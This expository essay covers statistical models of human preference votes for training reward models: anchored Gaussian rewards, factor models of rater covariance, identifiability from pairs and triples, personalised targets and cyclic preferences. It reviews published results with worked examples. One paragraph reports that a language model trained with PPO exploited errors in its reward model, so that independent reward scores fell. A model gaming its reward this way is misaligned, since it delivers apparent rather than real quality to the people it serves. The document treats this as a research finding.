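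A similar ambiguity arises when the noise depends on the rater. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) multiplies the utility gap by a scale that depends on information about the rater, such as age. As with rater reliabilities, the votes do not determine the unit of utility, so the model includes a known nonzero term in the formula for the scale. A rater's scale applies equally to all of that rater's comparisons, so it cannot make one response more divisive than another.

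### Two thresholds determine the mean and variance

Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with anchor labels, which record whether a response's utility reaches each of two fixed thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of reaching them. For a normal utility,

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s).

Applying the inverse of Φ to each probability gives two normal scores, z₁ and z₂, and two linear equations:

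r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂.

Subtracting the second from the first eliminates r, so

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

The solution is unique because a normal variable always has some probability of falling between the thresholds, which makes z₁ larger than z₂. A single threshold would give only one equation for two unknowns.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 90% of raters place the first response above 0 and 40% place it above 1. For the second response, the figures are 70% and 50%.

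| | z₁ | z₂ | Spread | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 1.282 | −0.253 | 1/1.535 = 0.65 | 0.65 × 1.282 = 0.83 |
| Second response | 0.524 | 0 | 1/0.524 = 1.91 | 1.91 × 0.524 = 1.00 |

The second response's mean is 0.165 higher, and the combined spread is √(0.65² + 1.91²), or 2.02, so the soft target for the second response is Φ(0.165/2.02), or 0.53. Bradley-Terry would represent this target as a small score gap of 0.12, which doesn't show that the second response is much more divisive. A developer who wanted to avoid bad answers would choose the first response, since its 10th percentile is 0 and the second's is −1.44.

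The spread is sensitive to small errors in the shares. If 60% of raters instead of 70% placed the second response above 0, a difference of one person in a group of ten, its spread would double to 3.95. The mean would remain 1.00, and the target would change only from 0.53 to 0.52. Anchor labels from a few raters can therefore give a usable target but a very unreliable variance.

In practice, the network learns from comparisons and anchor labels together. Its loss is

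L = L_pref + λL_anc.

L_pref is the usual soft-target loss, with the Gaussian formula as the model's probability. L_anc is the negative logarithm of the probability of a response's category. That probability is 1 − q₁ for the category below the lower threshold, q₁ − q₂ for the one between the thresholds, and q₂ for the one above the upper threshold. This is ordered probit with fixed thresholds and a separate spread for each response. Fang and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.1 in their experiments with language models.

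They also prove that the estimated means and spreads approach the true ones as the data grow. With a suitable choice of model size, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of comparisons or of anchor labels, whichever is smaller, α measures the smoothness of the true functions, and d is the number of features. This rate is of little practical use for a language model, whose internal state has thousands of features. With d = 3,000 and α = 2, ten times as much data would reduce the error by only about 0.15%.

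### The anchor labels in the experiments

The proof assumes that anchor labels come from draws of the latent utility, so the labels for a divisive response would vary as raters' opinions do. Fang and colleagues met this assumption in a simulation, where they knew the true means and spreads. The anchored model estimated both more accurately than an ordinary Gaussian model, and it was still clearly better when they corrupted up to 40% of the labels.

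For real text, they used three AI models to produce the labels. One was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model. The other two, the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including factual correctness and clarity, and the researchers combined these scores into a weighted sum. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the label shows whether a response is in the bottom quarter, the middle half or the top quarter.

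These labels lack the variation that the proof requires, because each response has one score from each source and therefore one fixed label. The anchor loss favours a spread near zero wherever the network can predict the label from the text. The spread stays large mainly where the score is hard to predict, which may have little to do with how much people disagree. Training on the comparisons still adjusts the spread to fit the human votes, but the comparisons alone cannot determine it.

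Anchoring weakened the correlation between predicted means and spreads, but that doesn't establish that the spreads measure disagreement. A better test would be to check whether the spreads predict which pairs raters disagree on, as Zhang and colleagues did for their own models with variances.

### Results with anchored models

Fang and colleagues trained on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, using vote shares as soft targets. In PersonalLLM, the "votes" came from its ten reward models. The team dropped evenly split pairs, where the distinction between "nearly equal" and "divisive" matters most. The base models were versions of Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for eight combinations of base model and dataset.

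| Base model and data | Bradley-Terry, soft targets | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
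| 3B, MultiPref | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| 3B, HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

Without anchors, the Gaussian model beat soft-target Bradley-Terry in four rows and lost in four. An anchored model had the highest accuracy in every row, but the best source of labels varied, so a developer who had to choose the source beforehand could do worse than with plain Bradley-Terry. With the 1B model, DeepSeek-Flash anchors lost to soft-target Bradley-Terry on PersonalLLM, and DeepSeek-Pro anchors lost to majority-label Bradley-Terry on MultiPref. Majority-label Bradley-Terry also had the lowest log loss of the six methods in the second row, 0.582 versus 0.590 for the best anchored model.

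The improvements were smaller on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. For the 8B model trained on HelpSteer2, soft-target Bradley-Terry and the Gaussian model both had 60.4% accuracy, and anchors raised this to between 61.3% and 61.8%. For the 3B model trained on MultiPref, soft-target Bradley-Terry did better, with 59.3% accuracy compared with 58.2% for the model with DeepSeek-Flash anchors.

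Fang and colleagues then used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref for best-of-N selection, in which a 1B language model generates up to 64 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. They scored the chosen answers on 500 prompts with UltraRM, a separate 13B reward model. The anchored models did best, especially those with Skywork anchors. Choosing answers by a low percentile of the predicted distribution improved the results further.

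The researchers also trained the language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the model towards higher-scoring answers. With the Gaussian model or majority-label Bradley-Terry as the reward, UltraRM's scores soon began to fall, which the researchers attribute to the language model exploiting errors in the reward. Modelling variance without anchors therefore did not prevent the decline, whereas anchored models gave strong and stable results throughout. The evidence is limited to one training dataset and to scores from UltraRM, itself a reward model, which may share preferences with the models that supplied the anchor labels.

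### Variance or distillation

The anchored models had an advantage unrelated to variance because they, unlike the baselines, learned from the judgments of stronger models. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, often improves accuracy by itself.

The appendix doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same anchor labels. It only reports the accuracy of the three label sources when they judge RewardBench themselves (93.1% for Skywork, 86.1% for DeepSeek-Pro and 81.7% for DeepSeek-Flash). A developer could easily run the missing control by keeping Bradley-Terry's fixed noise, adding a loss for the three anchor categories based on the same score, and training on the same labels. If accuracy rose as much as with the Gaussian model, the variance would not be the cause of the gain.

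The pattern of gains fits distillation fairly well. Skywork anchors raised the accuracy of the 1B Gaussian model trained on MultiPref by 18.9 points, from slightly below chance. The 8B Gaussian model trained on HelpSteer2 already scored higher than both DeepSeek models, and anchors changed its accuracy by at most 0.6 points, though at 88% it also had less room to improve. The 8B model trained on MultiPref with DeepSeek-Flash anchors reached 83.1%, slightly higher than DeepSeek-Flash itself, so it didn't merely copy the labels. It also learned from human votes, which could explain the difference whether or not the model has a variance.

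Using raters' own scores as anchors would avoid much of this problem. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response on a five-point scale, so a developer could place one threshold just below the middle score and the other just above it. The labels would then vary between people, as the proof requires.

Differences in leniency would still distort the variance. Suppose every rater finds A better than B by exactly 1 unit, but raters differ in how generously they score, with a standard deviation of 1. Each response's scores would then have a standard deviation of 1, and the Gaussian formula would give a target of Φ(1/√2), or 0.76, even though every rater would choose A in a direct comparison. The formula wrongly treats the two utilities as independent, when they move together because generous raters score both responses higher and strict raters score both lower.

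## Letting utilities vary together across raters

The Gaussian formula failed for generous and strict raters because it ignored covariance, which measures how far two utilities rise and fall together from one rater to the next. If A and B have variances σ_A² and σ_B² and covariance σ_AB, the variance of their difference is

s_AB = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2σ_AB,

and the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers A is

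Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √s_AB).

This is Thurstone's full law, with σ_AB in place of ρσ_Aσ_B. For the generous and strict raters, both variances and the covariance are 1, so the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the model correctly predicts that every rater prefers A. Leniency shifts both utilities equally, so it always cancels in the difference.

### Hidden tastes and loadings

Estimating a separate covariance for every pair of responses takes too many parameters. Even 129 responses have 8,385 variances and covariances. A factor model generates all of them from a few hidden tastes. It writes rater r's utility for response j as

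Uᵣⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼ₁fᵣ₁ + … + λⱼₖfᵣₖ + εᵣⱼ.

The f's are the rater's tastes, such as a liking for detail. The λ's are the response's loadings, which measure how strongly it appeals to each taste. The last term is noise specific to the response, with variance dⱼ. Across raters, each taste has mean 0 and variance 1, and the tastes and noise terms are all independent.

To find the covariance of two responses i and j, subtract the means, multiply the remainders λᵢ·fᵣ + εᵣᵢ and λⱼ·fᵣ + εᵣⱼ, and average over raters. Every product of two different tastes, or of a taste and a noise term, averages to zero, and every squared taste averages to 1. This leaves λᵢ·λⱼ. A response's own variance is λⱼ·λⱼ + dⱼ, because its squared noise does not average to zero. In matrix form,

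Σ = ΛΛᵀ + D,

where Λ has one row of loadings per response and D is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances. With three tastes, 129 responses need 516 parameters instead of 8,385. The variance of a difference becomes

s_ij = ‖λᵢ − λⱼ‖² + dᵢ + dⱼ,

so raters disagree most about pairs whose loadings are far apart.

Suppose the only taste in the model is a liking for detail. Response A is very detailed, with a loading of 1, B is fairly detailed, with a loading of 0.8, and C is brief, with a loading of −0.6. Each noise variance is 0.5. B and C have the same mean utility, and A's is 1 higher.

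| Pair | Covariance | Variance of the difference | Target for A | Target if the covariance is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| A and C | −0.6 | 3.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Raters who like detail value both A and B more, so their taste hardly affects the choice between A and B but strongly affects the choice between A and C. A model with separate variances but no covariance gives the two pairs nearly the same target.

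Raters who share a covariance matrix can still have opposite preferences, because a rater with personal tastes fᵣ has mean utilities μ + Λfᵣ. Raters share the loadings Λ and the distribution from which their tastes are drawn. Böckenholt (2006), in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses*, a review of psychological choice models, adds terms for known characteristics of the rater and known features of the option. He notes that individual differences are much easier to interpret if everyone judges the options by the same attributes.

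The simulated users in PersonalLLM fit this description, except that their weights are not normally distributed. The ten reward scores are the loadings, and each user's weights are their tastes. Simpson and Gurevych's model is also a factor model, with a few learned dimensions of taste.

Böckenholt warns that a linear form may be wrong if people choose the option closest to an ideal. For example, a rater might prefer 200 words to both 50 and 1,000. A factor model can still represent such preferences, but only if all raters penalise distance from their ideal equally. If a rater's ideal length is θ and the utility of length x is −(x − θ)², expanding the square gives −x² + 2θx − θ². The first term belongs in the response's mean, the second is a loading (2x) times a taste (θ), and the third is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect choices.

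### What separate votes cannot determine

Many covariance matrices give exactly the same choices. For example, suppose the utilities of responses A, B and C are independent, each with a variance of 1. Raising A's variance to 2 and giving A a covariance of 0.5 with each of the others leaves the variance of A − B at 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the variance of B − C does not change either. Even a full ranking by every rater could not show whether A divides raters more than B and C do, or divides them equally and is independent of B and C.

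*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes all the changes that leave every s_ij the same. Each one adds vᵢ + vⱼ to every entry σᵢⱼ, where v can be any list of numbers with one per response. Böckenholt calls Thurstone's original cases misleading because Case III, which has separate variances and no correlations, can't be distinguished from models in which the utilities are correlated.

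With n responses, the list v removes n degrees of freedom from the covariance. Fixing the unit removes one more, and fixing the zero of the mean utilities removes another. The total of n + 2 matches Tsai's result, reported in the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), that identifying the parameters requires n + 2 constraints when each rater judges several pairs. For eight responses, that leaves 34 of the 44 means, variances and covariances to estimate.

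If every vote comes from a different rater, or the dataset doesn't say who cast it, the variances of the differences are not identifiable either. The votes on a pair determine only the ratio of the mean gap to the standard deviation of the difference:

| | Mean utilities of A, B and C | Standard deviation of A − B | Standard deviation of B − C | Standard deviation of A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
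| First solution | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second solution | 1, 0.7, 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1 |

Both solutions give targets of 0.69 for A over B, 0.69 for B over C and 0.84 for A over C. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that any normal model with three or more options has infinitely many solutions, even after the analyst has fixed the zero and the unit. The problem is worst when all the mean utilities are equal, because every pairwise probability is then 0.5 whatever the covariance, and the votes contain no information about it.

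Ameli and colleagues nevertheless describe the variances of the differences as unique and identifiable. These variances are unique once the covariance matrix is known, but votes from unlinked raters do not determine that matrix. Assuming only a few tastes might determine the variances by ruling out most of the other possible matrices, but the result would then depend on that assumption.

Ameli and colleagues fitted a factor model to 1,374,996 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The data, from September 2024, covered 129 chatbots and 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs. They used the logistic curve in place of Φ and allowed three tastes. They also trained the models on 90% of the data and tested their predictions on the rest. The table shows the results with ties counted as half a win for each side and with ties left out.

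| Model | Parameters | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, ties as half wins | 129 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 1.46 |
| With separate variances | 258 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 1.48 |
| With three tastes | 645 | 17.4 | 27.1 | 1.55 |
| Bradley-Terry, no ties | 129 | 35.1 | 30.0 | 1.74 |
| With separate variances | 258 | 31.5 | 30.3 | 1.77 |
| With three tastes | 645 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 2.06 |

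The errors are in wins per pair, and the divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed shares. Using three tastes reduced the training error by 41% and 51%, but it hardly changed the held-out error and increased the held-out divergence, so most of the improvement was overfitting. In the models with parameters for ties, adding covariance sometimes lowered the held-out error slightly and sometimes raised it.

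Ameli and colleagues also used the fitted model to sort chatbots into performance tiers, and argue that covariance makes the relationships between chatbots easier to interpret. But these tiers depend partly on variances that pairwise votes do not clearly determine. The rankings are more robust, since any two of the 30 models the researchers tried, with or without covariance, produced rankings with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.96.

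### Choosing the best of three

Covariance visibly affects which response raters choose from a set of three. Let A and A′ be two wordings of the same answer, whose utilities have a correlation of 0.9, and let B be a different answer whose utility is independent of both. All three utilities have the same mean and a variance of 1. Raters split 50 to 50 on every pair, but 45% of them prefer B to both A and A′.

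To derive this figure, note that B wins when B − A and B − A′ are both positive. Each difference has a variance of 2. Their covariance is B's variance plus the covariance of A and A′, or 1.9, so their correlation ρ is 1.9/2 = 0.95. For options with equal means, *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (2020) gives the share that choose B as

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

which is 0.449. A and A′ get 27.5% each. The share depends on how similar A and A′ are:

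| Correlation of A and A′ | B is best | A is best | A′ is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 28% | 28% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, A and A′ always tie and split their wins equally. When A and A′ appeal to opposite tastes, B wins less than a third of the time because most raters find one of the other two attractive.

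A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pairs has to predict a one-third share for each option. Its extension to several options, the logit, gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. The ratio of two options' probabilities therefore does not depend on the other options available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues illustrate the problem with this property using Gerard Debreu's example of red and blue buses. Half of all travellers prefer red buses to blue ones, and travellers are evenly split between two companies' red buses. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, offering both companies' red buses would raise the red share from half to two-thirds, even though travellers' colour preferences have not changed.

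The duplicate example violates independence of irrelevant alternatives even though no rater's utilities change. Adding A′ takes more votes from A than from B because raters who like A also tend to like A′. If adding an option changed how much raters valued the others, that would be a context effect, which needs a different explanation.

The best-of-three shares, together with the pairwise votes, identify the covariance up to changes that have no effect on choices. The argument is easiest to see as geometry. Place the three responses at the corners of a triangle whose sides are the standard deviations of the differences:

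1. The votes on each pair give the ratio of the mean gap to the length of that side.
2. The share of raters who put B first then gives the correlation between B − A and B − C. With the pairwise probabilities fixed, the share rises steadily with this correlation. The correlation is also the cosine of the triangle's angle at B.
3. The shares for A and C give the other two angles. The angles determine the triangle's shape, and the choice of unit fixes its size.
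4. Multiplying each side by its ratio from the first step gives the mean gaps.

For the duplicates, the triangle is long and thin, with A and A′ close together and B far from both. The two solutions in the earlier table have triangles of different shapes, so B is the best of the three for 27% of raters in the first and 30% in the second. This difference is so small that telling the two solutions apart would take about 1,000 choices among the three.

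The proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues follows the same steps algebraically and extends them to any number of options. A side shared by two triangles has the same length in both, so overlapping triples put all the variances on one scale. The best-of-three shares for a single triple give only two free numbers for four unknowns, so the pairwise votes are also needed, and they give three more. A full ranking of the three responses contains both kinds of information.

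The researchers' claim to the first identifiability results is too strong, since Böckenholt's review already cites Tsai's analysis of what can be identified from rankings and paired comparisons. Their estimates of how much data is needed are more clearly new.

### How many triples

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that every possible ranking of any three options has a probability of at least γ. They then give an algorithm that estimates every mean and covariance to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

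N ≥ C · n² · ε⁻² · γ⁻²⁴ · log(n/δ) · log⁶(n/(γε))

rankings of three, where C is a constant. The algorithm chooses which triples raters see, so it needs on the order of n² of them instead of all n³.

This bound is too large to use for planning a study. Three options have six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and γ⁻²⁴ is at least about 5 × 10¹⁸. Halving γ multiplies the bound by 17 million. Near-duplicates make γ small because raters rarely rank another response between them. In the duplicate example, raters put A first, B second and A′ third only 5% of the time.

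The lower bound is more informative. If any pair appears in fewer than ε⁻² log(1/δ)/4 choices, no method can guarantee a covariance error below ε/4 with probability above 1 − δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, each pair needs about 300 choices. Eight responses have 28 pairs and each triple covers three of them, so a single prompt needs at least 2,800 choices. That requirement is for an error below 0.0125 when the average variance is 1, which is stricter than most developers would need. But even a rough estimate takes many choices. After 100 choices in the duplicate example, B's share of 45% would have a standard error of 5 points. One standard error either way gives shares of 40% and 50%, which correspond to correlations of 0.62 and 1.

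A developer with thousands of prompts therefore cannot estimate a separate covariance for each set of responses. A network can instead predict the loadings from the text, as a reward model predicts the score, so that choices on one prompt help estimate the loadings for another. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tried a version of this for films, using text embeddings as features.

### Predicting a person's next choice

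The researchers tested whether correlations help predict individual preferences. They sampled six items for each user, gave the model the user's ranking of four, and asked it which of the other two the user preferred. A logit model cannot use the ranking and gives every user the same prediction. They compared the logit model with normal models fitted to pairs and to best-of-three choices, and with matrix completion, a method from recommender systems that learns a list of tastes for each user and a matching list of loadings for each item.

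The simulated users had normally distributed utilities. The table gives the median accuracy for four of the eight settings.

| Means | Covariance | Logit | Normal, from pairs | Normal, from triples | Matrix completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | Strong, plus or minus 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| All zero | Random | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Random | Strong, plus or minus 1 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
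| Random | Random | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When all mean utilities were zero, the model fitted to pairs did no better than guessing, as the theory predicts. When the means differed but the strong covariance stayed the same, it did as well as the model fitted to triples. Pairwise votes can therefore contain useful information about covariance even though they do not identify it. The jump from 0.50 to 0.79 occurs in the least favourable case for pairs, and real responses to a prompt seldom all have the same mean utility.

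On real data the advantage over the logit nearly disappeared:

| Data | Logit | Normal, from pairs | Normal, from triples | Matrix completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| MovieLens films with at least 1,000 ratings | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Netflix films with at least 100,000 ratings | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Sushi that every user ranked | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

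The largest gain was 0.02, on one of the sushi datasets, and the MovieLens model in the table did slightly worse than the logit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong average preferences in these datasets, which leave little for personal tastes to add. The models fitted to pairs did worse than the logit in every test on real data, so a developer with only unlinked pairwise votes may do better without a covariance.

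The correlations were plausible, such as 0.56 between *Spider-Man* and its sequel and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. They also affected which items went well together. For a two-item sushi menu, the logit chose fatty tuna and tuna, the two safest items. The model fitted to triples chose sea urchin and tuna, because sea urchin divides people and appeals to those who care less for tuna. More people found their favourite on this menu than on the logit's.

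A developer who shows users several responses faces the same problem, because two popular but similar answers may serve fewer people than two different ones. The study did not test language-model responses, so the size of the benefit there is unclear. Unlike chatbot answers, the same film or type of sushi is judged by thousands of people.

### Several votes from one rater

Developers can learn about covariance without asking for triples if they record who cast each vote. Suppose 100 raters judge two pairs, each made up of a detailed and a brief answer. Both pairs split evenly, and the two utility differences have a correlation of 0.6. The numbers of raters are then:

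| | Detailed answer in second pair | Brief answer in second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer in first pair | 35 | 15 |
| Brief answer in first pair | 15 | 35 |

A rater who chose the detailed answer in the first pair will do so again with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.6)/π, or 0.70. If we know nothing about the rater, the probability is 0.50. If the developer deletes the rater identities, only the totals of 50 and 50 remain, and these would be the same if the correlation were zero.

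The two pairs can belong to different prompts. If one consists of A and B and the other of C and D, the covariance of the two differences is

σ_AC − σ_AD − σ_BC + σ_BD = (λ_A − λ_B)·(λ_C − λ_D).

Raters therefore don't all need to judge the same responses if a network can predict the loadings from the text. If the votes were divided equally, each of MultiPref's 189 raters would have cast about 210, compared with about 36 per rater in HelpSteer2 and 19 in HelpSteer3. We could therefore learn the most about each rater from MultiPref, although 189 people are a small sample of possible tastes.

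If one rater judges all three pairs among A, B and C, the votes usually reveal that rater's ranking, so they can replace a best-of-three choice. They don't reveal a ranking if they form a cycle.

Böckenholt points out that several sets of choices from each rater can also show whether tastes last. Only lasting tastes help predict what a rater will choose next week. In the duplicate example, B's 45% might come from people who always like the answer in A and A′, or from people who were in the mood for it that day. Three-way choices that aren't linked by rater would look the same in both cases.

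*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also raises the possibility that some disagreement comes from raters who have no preference but must pick a winner. Their forced choices would be random and would not predict their choices on other pairs, so linking each rater's votes can help here too. A tie option would address the problem more directly.

### Types of rater

A model can also divide raters into a few types, each with its own utilities, instead of giving them continuous tastes. In the earlier example of ten raters, six chose detailed answers 90% of the time and four chose brief answers 90% of the time. A new rater from this population picks the detailed answer with probability 0.58. After one vote for a detailed answer, the probability that the rater belongs to the larger type rises from 0.60 to 0.54/0.58 = 0.93, and the target for the detailed answer in that rater's next comparison rises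 to 0.84. If the first vote is for a brief answer, the target falls to 0.21. Unlike the reliability model, this approach treats both types as equally consistent.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis study DPO with hidden rater types. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that binary labels can mix the preferences of different subpopulations in ways that no analysis can undo without further structure, and that richer feedback, such as ternary preferences, is needed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) credits Qin and colleagues with the similar result that identifying the distribution of preferences requires rankings of three or more responses. Recent extensions of DPO estimate types with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between computing each rater's probable type and updating each type's preferences.

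These results are consistent with the claim that linked pairs reveal covariance, because estimating covariance is a different goal from identifying the full distribution of tastes. With two votes per rater, a developer can measure how often choices agree, which is enough to estimate a correlation if utilities are normal. Many other distributions of taste, including two sharply divided camps, could produce the same rate of agreement. The developer therefore needs more votes per rater or richer choices to learn whether raters form camps, but not to fit a normal approximation.

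*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the average reward across users with different preferences cannot be estimated from anonymous preference data. Recording which user cast each vote does not by itself remove this limit, because the votes still show only which option each user preferred, not how strongly.

### Personalised targets

Once the analyst has fitted the loadings, a rater's earlier votes lead to a target for that rater alone. Let mᵣ be the estimated tastes of rater r and Vᵣ the covariance of the remaining uncertainty about them. With δ = λ_A − λ_B, the target for A over B is approximately

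Φ((μ_A − μ_B + δ·mᵣ) / √(d_A + d_B + δᵀVᵣδ)).

For a rater with no earlier votes, mᵣ is zero and Vᵣ is the identity matrix, so the target is the pooled one. Each vote then moves mᵣ towards tastes that would explain it and reduces Vᵣ.

In the example of detailed and brief answers, the means are equal and the correlation between pairs is 0.6. If each difference has a variance of 1, the taste for detail accounts for 0.6 of it and noise for 0.4. After one vote for a detailed answer, the rater's estimated taste is 0.62 standard deviations above average, with a remaining variance of 0.62. The formula then gives a target of 0.71, close to the exact 0.70. After two votes for detailed answers the exact target is 0.79, and after one vote each way it is 0.50. If the developer knew that a rater's taste was one standard deviation above average, the target would be 0.89.

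A low-rank personalised reward model uses the same product of tastes and loadings, but usually learns each rater's tastes as ordinary parameters instead of treating them as draws from a population. Matrix completion works this way, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that it needs many observations per user to learn the distribution of choices. With few votes, freely fitted tastes can become extreme for the same reason that unshrunk vote shares do. A population distribution pulls them towards the average and gives a sensible target for a rater the model has never seen, but it pulls in the wrong direction for someone whose tastes are truly unusual.

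Personalised targets are of little use for training an ordinary reward model, which receives only the prompt and the response. Its loss is linear in the target, so training on a separate target for each rater has the same effect as training on their average. If the raters of a pair are a random sample of the population, that average is an estimate of the pooled target. To benefit from personalisation, the reward model also has to take the rater's identity or estimated tastes as input.

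The factor model can still correct a pooled target when the raters of a pair are not a random sample. Suppose a detailed answer and a brief one have equal mean utilities, but everyone who compared them has a taste for detail one standard deviation above average. The detailed answer would win 89% of their votes, although the whole population would split evenly. If those raters' votes on other pairs reveal their taste, the analyst can set the target near 0.50. An analyst who used the vote share, or a Bradley-Terry fit that ignores who voted, would mistake the 89% for the population's preference.

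## Whether a shared covariance can represent intransitive raters

A covariance matrix shared by all raters cannot produce a majority cycle, in which most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. It also cannot make a single rater's votes cycle if the rater keeps the same utilities for A, B and C across all three comparisons. Real votes sometimes cycle, but the raters who cast them may still have transitive preferences.

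### Three sources of cyclic votes

Wavering or careless raters produce cycles by chance. If a rater tosses a fair coin for each of the three comparisons, two of the eight equally likely results are cycles, so one triad in four is cyclic. Suppose instead that the rater's mean utilities are 2, 1 and 0, and every vote adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each utility. The rater then picks the better response with probability 0.76 for adjacent responses and 0.92 for the best and worst, and about 10% of triads are still cyclic. Majorities can also cycle by chance. If an odd number of raters vote on each pair and all three responses are equally popular, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time.

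Transitive preferences can also add up to a cyclic majority, a result known as the Condorcet paradox. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic adviser who always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. From closest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks the adviser chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although the adviser's preferences on any one day are transitive. Three equal groups of raters with these rankings would produce the same vote shares.

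Finally, a rater may be reliably cyclic. Suppose a rater picks whichever response is better on at least two of three qualities:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Response B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Response C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A rater might prefer whichever response is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. If A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity, this rater would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A every time. No set of three utilities could describe those preferences.

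### Why Gaussian majorities never cycle

In a Gaussian model with any covariance, the probability of preferring A to B is Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√s_AB), where s_AB is the variance of the difference between the two utilities. The denominator is positive, so it can change how far the probability is from 0.5 but not which side of 0.5 it is on. A majority therefore prefers A to B exactly when μ_A > μ_B. A cycle of majorities would require μ_A > μ_B, μ_B > μ_C and μ_C > μ_A, which is impossible. Regenwetter and colleagues cite Halff (1976) for this result.

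Giving each rater personal tastes does not avoid the limit. Those tastes change the rater's mean utilities, but the same argument then applies to the rater's own repeated votes.

The proof works because the difference between two jointly normal utilities has its median at its mean. Utilities with lopsided distributions can produce cyclic majorities even when they are independent. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of Efron's dice, four dice with unusual numbers on their faces:

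| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

Each die beats the next with probability 2/3, and D beats A with the same probability. If the faces were the utilities that raters assign to four responses, the majority preferences would cycle. A random-utility model can therefore have cyclic majorities, but a Gaussian one can't.

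### Stochastic transitivity

Covariance does allow some patterns that simpler models forbid. Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C, each with a probability of at least 0.5. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* defines three degrees of consistency for the remaining pair:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: the probability of preferring A to C is at least 0.5.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: it is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.
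- Strong stochastic transitivity: it is at least the larger of the other two.

Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, and every pair has the same noise. A Gaussian model with covariance satisfies only moderate stochastic transitivity.

To see why it satisfies the moderate form, note that the standard deviation of a difference behaves like a distance. The difference between A and C is the sum of the differences A − B and B − C, and the standard deviation of a sum is never greater than the sum of the standard deviations. Hence

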